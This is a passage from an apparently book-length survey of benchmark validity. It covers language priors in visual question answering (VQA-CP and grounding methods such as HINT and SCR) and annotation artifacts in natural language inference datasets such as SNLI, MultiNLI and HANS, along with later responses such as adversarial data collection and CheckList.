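| Balanced, original size | Balanced | 41.47% | 51.88% | 56.08% | 14.61 points |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.01% | 54.57% | 59.14% | 16.13 points |

MCB lost 6.14 points when the test data changed. Weaker priors could account for all of that loss, because the question-only model, which received no pictures, lost 6.81 points. Harder pictures could also have contributed to MCB's loss, since each new photograph was chosen to resemble the old one. MCB's accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, where the priors had been especially strong, dropping from 81.20% to 70.40%.

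Retraining on the full balanced dataset brought MCB's accuracy back up by 4.92 points to 59.14%, close to its original level. Balanced data of the original size accounted for 1.86 points of this recovery, and the larger training set accounted for the other 3.06.

MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12.15 points on the old dataset to 16.13 on the new one, so the picture accounted for more of the accuracy there. The ranking did not change, however. MCB was ahead of the co-attention model in every row of the table, and both were ahead of the question-only model. Anyone who had used the original leaderboard only to choose between these models would have made the same choice with the new dataset.

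### What balancing left in place

Much of the question-only model's 43.01% score is unavoidable and doesn't show that the dataset is still biased. When a question has two pictures with different answers, a model that can't see them will give the same answer twice and can still be right once. On yes/no questions in the new contest's test set, a program that always answered "yes" scored 61.20%. The question-only model scored 67.01%, so using the wording of the questions added only 5.81 percentage points.

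Some priors survived because the pairing was incomplete. For 22% of the original questions, workers could not find a suitable second photograph among the 24. They often had nothing to choose from when asked for a banana that wasn't yellow, for example. In about 9% of cases, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as before, so the pair did not serve its purpose.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, report that "2" was the answer to 31% of "How many" questions in the original training data and 27% in the balanced data. They also found that models' wrong answers tended to be the ones most common in training. This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the image than it may seem, because a model that uses the image but is uncertain of the number would also do well to guess a common one.

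The paired photographs give more direct evidence. Goyal and colleagues counted how often the co-attention model gave the same answer to both photographs in a pair. It did so for 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data and for 49.4% after training on the balanced data. The share of pairs it got entirely right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. Balanced training made the model more responsive to the picture, but it still gave the same answer to both photographs in about half of the pairs, even though people could easily see the difference between them.

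The training and test questions still shared whatever priors remained, which later researchers addressed with VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. The balanced dataset made it possible to score pairs, but the contest still ranked models by average accuracy. For the 2017 contest, VQA (2017) asked authors to report accuracy on the standard test set, as before, without asking for pair scores or a question-only baseline. After balanced training, the co-attention model had an average accuracy above 50%, but it answered correctly for both photographs in fewer than one pair in five.

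## Did the methods built to fix language priors make models look at the image?

Models lost so much accuracy when the usual answers differed between training and test that researchers began designing methods to recover it. Within two years, the best methods had raised accuracy by about ten points. Later experiments showed that a model could gain about as much without using the image any better.

### A test set with different usual answers

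In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), an out-of-distribution test, in which the patterns linking inputs to answers differ from those in training. They built it entirely from published questions, which they grouped by question type, meaning the first few words, and by correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if one is "white" and the other "black". A program then assigned each whole group to either training or test. The version made from VQA v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

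In the version made from the original dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs, and almost all the words in the test questions also occur in training. Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a model that uses the image should still recognise black objects at test time, even if "white" was the usual answer in training.

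MCB, the winner of the 2016 contest, scored 59.71% on VQA v2 and 36.33% on VQA-CP, the re-split version. A question-only model's score fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. A stacked attention network scored slightly higher than a neural module network on VQA v2 (52.02% to 51.62%) but lower on VQA-CP (24.96% to 27.47%).

These falls don't prove that the models ignored the image, since VQA-CP also penalises a model that uses the image but guesses the usual answer when unsure. MCB still scored more than twice as high as the question-only model.

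VQA-CP soon became a ranking of its own. It used the usual scoring rule, so it was easy to adopt, and the low scores left plenty of room for improvement. The paper that introduced VQA-CP also introduced a model, GVQA, that scored 31.30%. Later papers reported 41.17%, 47.11% and then 49.45%, and presented each score as a new state of the art.

### Penalising what the question gives away

One family of remedies adds a question-only branch, a small network that tries to answer without the image. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached such a branch to the part of the model that encodes the question as a list of numbers. If the branch can predict the answer from those numbers, the encoding contains a language prior. The branch learns to reduce its own error, $L_Q$, while the encoder learns to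 reduce

$$L_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda L_Q$$

where $L_{\text{VQA}}$ is the error of the whole model. The minus sign sets the two against each other, because the encoder does better when the branch does worse. The number $\lambda$ controls the strength of this pressure. If it is too high, the encoding loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also added a term that favours models whose confidence rises once they have the image.

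They applied the method to UpDn, a widely used model that applies attention to objects detected in the image. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports the results by question type. Overall accuracy on VQA-CP rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.27% to 65.49%, but accuracy on "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, fell from 46.05% to 35.48%.

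RUBi instead multiplies the model's score for each answer during training by a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the branch. In Cadene and colleagues' example, the question is about the colour of a banana and the branch favours "yellow". The multiplication lowers the error for a photograph of a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from it. It raises the error for a green banana from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more. The researchers remove the branch after training. RUBi raised their own model's accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%, but none of the gain came from "other" questions.

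Cadene and colleagues also checked whether RUBi changed which parts of the picture models attended to. They compared the models' attention with maps of the regions people had needed to answer each question. On a scale where random attention scores 0 and people score 0.623, RUBi changed three models' scores from 0.431 to 0.443, from 0.191 to 0.210, and from 0.449 to 0.446. These models were trained on the original VQA dataset instead of VQA-CP, so the scores are weak evidence about the models behind the headline result, but they show no sign of a large change.

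More dependence on the image isn't always an improvement either. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) applied the first kind of branch to a similar model. Accuracy rose from 37.87% to 45.69% on the older version of VQA-CP, but fell from 65.79% to 46.94% on held-out questions with the same priors as the training set. In the examples they inspected, the new model often ignored important words in the question and gave too much weight to whatever stood out in the picture.

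### Training on the regions that people used

The second family of remedies tells the model which parts of the picture matter. For about 6% of the questions in the VQA dataset, researchers had shown people a blurred photograph and let them sharpen the regions they needed. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used these maps to train UpDn. Their method, HINT, first calculates how much the score of the correct answer would change if the features of each region $r$ changed slightly. This sensitivity, $\alpha_r$, measures the region's importance to the model. HINT then finds every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, and adds a penalty for each pair:

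$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\,\in\,S} \left|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r\right| + \lambda L_{\text{VQA}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of misranked pairs. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also trained the model's attention weights to match the human maps, but accuracy was 39.37%, no better than before. To find out why, they masked one region at a time and measured the effect on the answer. The attention weights had a correlation of only 0.10 with these effects, compared with 0.48 for the sensitivities, so a model can attend to the right region and still take its answer from the question.

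Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed a different fault in a model that was asked what a man was eating. It relied on the region with a banana but answered "hot dog", which was more common in training. Their method, SCR, penalises the model when a wrong answer depends on the key region more than the correct answer does. SCR scored 49.45% on VQA-CP with regions taken from people's written explanations, and 48.47% with regions found simply by matching nouns in the question and answer to detected objects.

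Both papers included evidence of better grounding. In a model trained on VQA v2, HINT raised the correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. SCR reduced the share of test questions with the "hot dog" fault from 35.5% to 19.6%, but this share counts only wrong answers, so any method that made the model more accurate would lower it somewhat. Neither paper reported results with the wrong regions marked.

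### Wrong regions worked equally well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained UpDn with HINT and SCR using the human cues, and again with the cues reversed, so that the regions people had found least useful counted as the most important. They also replaced the cues with random numbers.

| Training method | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training | VQA v2 validation, after retraining |
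|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, reversed cues | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random cues | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, reversed cues | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random cues | 49.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| Zeroed answers, no cues | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

HINT still reached 48.1% and SCR 49.2% when the researchers drew new random numbers on every pass through the data. They found no statistically significant difference between the versions of either method. The human cues may have had some effect on overall accuracy, but it must be tiny compared with a gain of eight or nine points.

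Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, a general term for anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. To test this explanation, they devised the method in the last row, which uses no information about regions at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's scores $P$ are from a target. The first target, $A$, represents the correct answers. The second is zero for every possible answer, so training penalises the model even when it is right. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training questions was enough to reach 48.9% accuracy.

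Such a crude penalty works because VQA-CP splits the data so that "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. Anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" will raise its test score. The penalty raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 69.8%, but on "other" questions only from 47.2% to 47.8%.

The fall in training accuracy fits this account. The picture contains the answer in both training and test, so a model that had learned to use it should do well on both, but every method gained on the test and lost between 6 and 14 points in training. Shrestha and colleagues recommend that authors report both figures. The fall supports this account but doesn't prove it, and it is weaker evidence than the random cues. Some training accuracy comes from memorised answers, so a model that gave up its priors could lose accuracy in training even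 if it used the picture better.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding directly, as the share of correct answers that were improperly grounded:

$$\text{CPIG} = \frac{\text{correct answers with improper grounding}}{\text{all correct answers}} \times 100\%$$

They counted an answer as improperly grounded if the region with the most influence on it was not among the three most relevant regions. With human cues, 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's failed this check. The check is strict, because detected regions often overlap and the fourth most relevant may show the same object. If a picture has 36 regions, as in Wu and Mooney's version of UpDn, picking one at random would fail about 92% of the time. HINT did better than that, but it was far from making answers depend reliably on the right part of the picture.

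### A random guesser that beat trained models

If weakening the habit of answering "no" raises the score, reversing the habit should raise it further. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested this with three other researchers in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose that 90 of the 100 training questions of some type have the answer "no" and 10 have the answer "yes", and that the test set has the opposite proportions. A program that guesses at random, in proportion to the training frequencies, answers "no" 90% of the time. On the test it is right in

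$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of cases. Now give each answer a weight of one divided by its training count. The weights are 1/90 for "no" and 1/10 for "yes", a ratio of 1 to 9, so the program answers "yes" 90% of the time. It is now right in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of cases, without using the picture or anything in the question beyond its first few words.

On the real test, the inverted guesser scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.78%. It also scored higher on questions about numbers, 49.30% to 31.12%. On "other" questions, which have more than a thousand possible answers, it scored 0.02%.

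| | Held-out questions, training priors | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no only | Test, "other" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 2.57% |
| Inverted random guesser | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 0.02% |
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 43.95% |
| UpDn, top answer struck out | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 22.26% |
| UpDn, random-image penalty | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 44.20% |

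For the fourth row, the researchers took a trained model and always discarded its highest-scoring answer, and its overall score on VQA-CP went up. For the last row, they paired questions with the wrong pictures during training and penalised the model for favouring the correct answer. This simple method beat the best published overall score in the comparison, 52.01%, but lowered accuracy by more than ten points on questions with the same priors as the training set.

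Teney and colleagues found three common practices that made such methods look good. The first was relying on how VQA-CP was built. Many methods exploited, by design or by accident, the fact that the usual answers were nearly reversed between training and test, and some even used the question types that had determined the split. Such a method may be useless against a different bias, such as one in the images.

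The second practice was using the test set to choose between versions of a model. VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate set researchers normally use for this. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score may unknowingly select for inversion. Grand and Belinkov chose their models this way, but they said so, explained that they wanted to stay comparable with earlier work, and reported results for a wide range of settings.

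Third, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2 and tested it there to check that a method hadn't harmed ordinary accuracy. But inversion does nothing if "yes" and "no" are equally common in training, because their inverse weights are then equal. On yes/no questions from VQA v2, the ordinary guesser scored 65.55% and the inverted one 64.11%, so inversion looked harmless. On questions held out from VQA-CP's own training set, the ordinary guesser scored 70.10% and the inverted one 55.36%.

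Information about the test set may also have leaked into training. Teney and colleagues noticed that answers to the questions with human attention maps happen to be distributed more like those in the test set than those in the training set. Methods trained on these questions could have benefited from that, even with random cues. But a leak can't be the whole explanation, because zeroing the answers worked about as well on random samples of the training data.

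Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful. They advised researchers to test the same trained model on both the test set and 8,000 held-out training questions, and to focus on "other" questions, where inversion doesn't help much. On these questions, the gains were smaller. The random-image penalty raised accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered it by about two points on held-out questions. A method called "unshuffling" raised accuracy from 43.33% to 48.06% and lowered it by less than one point on held-out questions. So some of this work probably did reduce the reliance on priors, though it improved accuracy by a few points rather than ten.

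### What human cues can add

Shrestha and colleagues' results partly support HINT and SCR. With human cues, both methods had a lower share of improperly grounded answers than with wrong cues. Overall accuracy was tied, but the results differed by question type. SCR scored 70.3% on yes/no questions and 48.0% on "other" questions with human cues, compared with 74.7% and 45.1% with random cues. Human cues therefore seem to have helped on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, though for HINT the difference was only 0.6 points.

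In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) made fuller use of human annotations. Their method trains a model to answer correctly when given only the important regions and to be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones. It also reduces the influence of unimportant regions and, like HINT, brings the model's ranking of regions closer to people's. They tested UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, which consists of computer-generated scenes, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which use photographs, re-splitting all three datasets in the same way as VQA-CP.

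| Accuracy on the shifted test | UpDn | VisFIS, human cues | VisFIS, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.80% | 43.78% | 33.28% |
| GQA | 31.80% | 34.88% | 29.93% |
| VQA-HAT, "other" questions | 28.76% | 31.21% | 27.51% |

This time the gains depended on correct cues, since random cues lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Human cues also raised accuracy on ordinary test questions by one to three points. That is much closer to what one would expect from better grounding than the earlier pattern of gains on one test and losses on the other. The older methods, including HINT and SCR, typically did no better in this comparison than models trained without human cues.

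Ying and colleagues also found that a convincing heatmap can be poor evidence of grounding. They call an explanation plausible if it highlights the regions a person would use, and faithful if it highlights the regions the model used. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness.

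Ying and colleagues also tested whether validity checks help predict how a model behaves on new data. Across many models, accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test. Adding three measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons gave 0.852, and the best of the three had a correlation of only 0.333 by itself. They conclude that they can't recommend these measures as predictors. But if models can pass the shifted test without grounding, a good measure of grounding might well fail to predict their scores.

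### Measuring grounding on GQA

GQA, which Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning released in 2019, is better suited to such measurements than VQA-CP. A program generated its questions from detailed annotations of the objects in each photograph, so for most questions the dataset records which regions matter. Hudson and Manning also proposed a grounding score, which measures how much of a model's attention falls on those regions. HINT's experiments suggest that such a score is weak evidence of grounding, since attention was only weakly related to which regions affected the answer. Later studies of grounding used GQA's annotations but defined their own measures.

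One obstacle is that many of these models receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the photograph itself. The detector may miss or misdescribe the object in question, and training can hardly teach a model to rely on an object that is missing from its input. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that because of such errors, much of the training and testing of grounding methods has used inaccurate data. In their experiments, the methods could be much more effective when the evaluation corrected for this problem.

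In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz asked whether the shifted tests require grounding at all. They used FPVG, a measure that counts an answer as grounded if it stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. On a version of GQA re-split like VQA-CP, UpDn answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, with 14.94 points coming from grounded answers and 29.66, about two thirds, from ungrounded ones. On ordinary test questions, 71% of correct answers were ungrounded, so changing the priors helped only a little. Ungrounded correct answers also outnumbered grounded ones on VQA-CP.

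These shares probably overstate the problem, because FPVG also counts an answer as ungrounded when a model got it from the image but would have guessed the same answer without the relevant object.

Reich and Schultz built a stricter test from counterfactual pairs, keeping each question but changing the relevant object. Their models received a verbal description of each object, so the researchers could turn a cat into a dog by editing the description. UpDn scored 40.09% with the original descriptions and 16.27% with the edited ones. Ungrounded correct answers made up only 3.70 points of the second score, so this test is hard to pass without using the relevant evidence.

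They then retrained UpDn with corrected descriptions that always included the relevant object. The usual answers in training were the same as before, but the model scored 64.36% on the edited questions. Its score on the original questions barely changed. This is good evidence that models can learn to use the relevant object when their training data reliably contain it. It doesn't show that they can recognise the object in a photograph, because the input already contained the word for it, such as "dog". The questions also asked only for the names of objects.

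Reich and Schultz still used VQA-CP as one of their tests in 2024. They conclude that accuracy on such tests is not reliable evidence of grounding. They also report that researchers judge methods for improving grounding mainly by their effect on accuracy, and much less by whether grounding improves.

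## What did annotation artifacts reveal about language benchmarks?

Tests of language understanding had the same weakness as tests that ask questions about pictures. In one of the most widely used, a model has to compare two sentences, so researchers could hide one and measure how accurate the model still was. Three groups tried this independently in 2018, and all found that models could often get the right answer from a single sentence.

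### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The model chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it could be either. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) quote one researcher's view that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

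The two largest datasets were SNLI, which appeared in 2015 and has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, a later extension. SNLI's premises are Flickr photo captions, while MultiNLI's come from a wider range of sources, including fiction, letters and telephone calls. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

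All three labels are correct. But the workers had to invent many sentences, and they seem to have relied on a few habits to do it quickly. They made the premise vaguer to get an entailment, added a purpose to get a neutral sentence, and added "not" to get a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call the clues left by these habits "annotation artifacts."

### Guessing the label without the premise

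To measure how well the clues predicted the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It ignored word order except for which words were adjacent. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a single word points to a label:

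$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{number of hypotheses with that word and that label}}{\text{number of hypotheses with that word}}$$

The result for contradiction was 0.88 with "sleeping" and 1.00 with "Nobody." The captions usually describe people doing something, and the easiest way to contradict them is to write that the person is sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues found that "cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. No single word was very common, so the classifier's score came from many small clues.

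Hypothesis length was another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 words, counting punctuation marks, because workers made sentences neutral by adding details. About 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Among all entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. An example in the instructions paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" both became signs of entailment.

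### What the hard examples show

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. They tested three strong models that received both sentences. One, ESIM, scored 85.8% on SNLI overall, 92.6% on the easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 74.1% overall and 59.3% on the hard examples.

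"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that natural language inference models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. Test examples were counted as hard if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got them wrong, and easy if it got them right. The model ESIM scored 21 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones, which is good evidence that artifacts helped. But a model that copied the classifier's guesses would have scored 0% on the hard examples. ESIM labelled most of them correctly, so it must have used the premise or clues that the classifier had missed.

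Later models did better on the hard examples. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran six models on SNLI and on the same hard subset. The last three had been pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text.

| Model | All of SNLI | Hard subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 69.3% | 15.2 points |
| DAM | 85.8% | 72.0% | 13.8 points |
| ESIM | 87.6% | 75.2% | 12.4 points |
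| BERT | 90.5% | 80.3% | 10.2 points |
| XLNet | 90.9% | 80.7% | 10.2 points |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 82.7% | 9.0 points |

The ranking is the same in both columns, and the difference shrinks as accuracy rises. As with image backgrounds, competition on ordinary accuracy seems to have reduced the weakness without removing it. Liu and colleagues also built a harder subset, in which every telltale phrase pointed to the wrong label, and RoBERTa scored 75.8% on it.

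### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on ten inference datasets to test whether SNLI and MultiNLI were unusually bad. On six of the datasets, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Its largest gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to match a given label. On the other four, including SICK, it scored the same as the baseline.

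The model's successes had different causes. In the FN+ dataset, a program had replaced words in existing sentences, often making them ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Ungrammatical sentences were usually not entailed, so the model could improve its accuracy by detecting grammatical errors.

On another dataset, SPR, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.57%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences. Anyone who knows what the words mean can judge many of SPR's hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", without a premise. Those examples can't test whether a model uses the premise, though Poliak and colleagues don't consider relying on word meanings wrong in the way that exploiting bad grammar is.

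They recommended that future reports on inference datasets include a hypothesis-only baseline, and that anyone proposing a new model compare it with a version that sees only the hypotheses.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the premise with the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three such shortcuts. Each is a rule for deciding that the premise entails the hypothesis, and each gives the correct label for most of the MultiNLI training examples to which it applies.

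| Rule: assume entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule gets wrong | MultiNLI examples for and against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
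| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

The rules are nested, so the first row includes the examples in the other two. The 261 examples that break the first rule are less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples. If the test set has a similar share, a model that always followed the rule would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, too little to notice on a leaderboard.

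McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The rules give the right answer for only half of the templates. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored about 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, but in most other cases they scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

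Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while the models got almost all pairs of one type wrong. This imbalance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop on hard examples, because a model that simply found the sentences difficult would make mistakes on both types.

BERT recognised 49% of the time that a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't establish that the doctor resigned. But it was never right about pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other experiments had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which rarely required that ability.

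To test this explanation, they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, compared with 84.1%). They also left some sentence types out of the added data to see whether what the models learned would carry over to those types. It did for some, but for others BERT seemed to have learned a new shortcut. For example, it began to reject every hypothesis whose premise was in the passive voice.

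### Arguments without the argument

On one small dataset, shortcuts seem to explain a model's entire success. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. For example, if the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, the right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

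*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) found that simple neural networks did no better than guessing in one experiment, and concluded that shortcuts based on words and phrases would not be enough to solve the task. BERT later reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), found this surprising because the task requires knowledge of the world that nobody had given the model.

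When trained on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, BERT still reached 71% accuracy in its best run. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples. In those cases, the warrant with "not" was right 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of every test example. They negated the claim, for example to "Google is a harmful monopoly", which made the other warrant correct. A model that uses only the warrants therefore gets exactly one example in each pair right. On this version, BERT averaged 50% and its best run reached 53%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for this dataset, though BERT had little chance to learn much about arguments from only 1,210 training examples.

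### Harder benchmarks

One response was to replace the old tests with harder ones. GLUE, a popular benchmark that combined nine language tasks, including MultiNLI, ranked models by their average score. Just over a year after its release, the best model scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight tasks, most of them new. They asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and dropped those that were too easy for a BERT-based model or too hard for untrained people.

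This gave models room to improve, but a task can be hard for BERT and still contain artifacts. SuperGLUE still ranked models by average score. As in GLUE, entrants also had to submit answers to a diagnostic set, which experts had written to show which features of language a model could handle. On GLUE's diagnostic set, models had reached 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, even as they passed people on the main ranking. The organisers displayed diagnostic results beside the leaderboard but did not count them in the score.

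In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers a premise and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. Workers saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked that the label was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process.

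The method made the model harder to fool. Workers needed 3.4 attempts on average in the first round and 6.4 in the next two, and the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from about 18% to 8 or 9%. Nie and colleagues report that hypothesis-only models did poorly on the new test sets. They also reserved some workers for the test set, so a model couldn't benefit from having learned those workers' habits.

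Adding the new data and some other data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on the adversarial test from 31.1% to 53.7%. Its accuracy on the established test, SNLI, stayed at 92.6%, whereas many of the remedies for images lowered accuracy on the established tests.

But a low score on such a test is weak evidence of a model's ability. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model ever makes mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. BERT scored 0% on the first round because the test consisted of examples it had got wrong.

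*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a public platform where people write examples meant to fool the best current models over several rounds. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a way to rank models on the platform. Researchers upload the model itself instead of its answers, so the platform can also measure speed, memory use and robustness. Robustness is the closest of these to a validity check, and Ma and colleagues note that leaderboards had traditionally left robustness out.

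### Small changes and tests of single skills

Other researchers kept the existing datasets and added tests to them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the counterfactual pair to a larger group. Experts make several small changes to a test example and give each version its correct label. Under a metric called contrast consistency, a model gets credit for a group only if it labels every version correctly. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four versions in a group of four right only about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

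*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. Its tool, CheckList, helps people write many simple tests for particular skills, such as handling negation. CheckList has three types of test (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). For a model that judges whether a review is favourable, a minimum functionality test might check that it classifies "The food was not good" as unfavourable. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the restaurant's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, such as adding a complaint.

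CheckList found serious failures in commercial systems as well as in leading research models. A team responsible for one commercial product had already tested it extensively, but found new bugs using CheckList. In a second trial, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Finding these bugs helps developers improve a product whether or not the results appear on a leaderboard.

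### Reweighting the training data

Researchers have also tried to weaken the artifacts in existing datasets. The obvious method is to delete the examples that give the label away, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create new artifacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the label is not contradiction.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept all the examples and gave each a weight:

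$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

Here $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$ given only the hypothesis $h$. If the hypothesis makes contradiction 90% likely and the correct label is contradiction, the example gets a weight of about 1.1. If the hypothesis makes entailment only 5% likely but the correct label is entailment, the example gets a weight of 20. The model therefore learns most from examples with misleading wording. The researchers softened the weights because a small error in a low probability would change the weight greatly.

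In one version of the method, accuracy on SNLI, the benchmark used to rank models, fell from 87.0% to 83.6%, while accuracy on its hard examples rose from 73.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy also rose by one or two points on SICK and JOCI, two datasets whose hypotheses were not written by crowd workers.

Testing on a second dataset doesn't always remove the advantage a model gains from artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI also did better than chance on MultiNLI and SICK.

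### Does an artifact mean that the reasoning is invalid?

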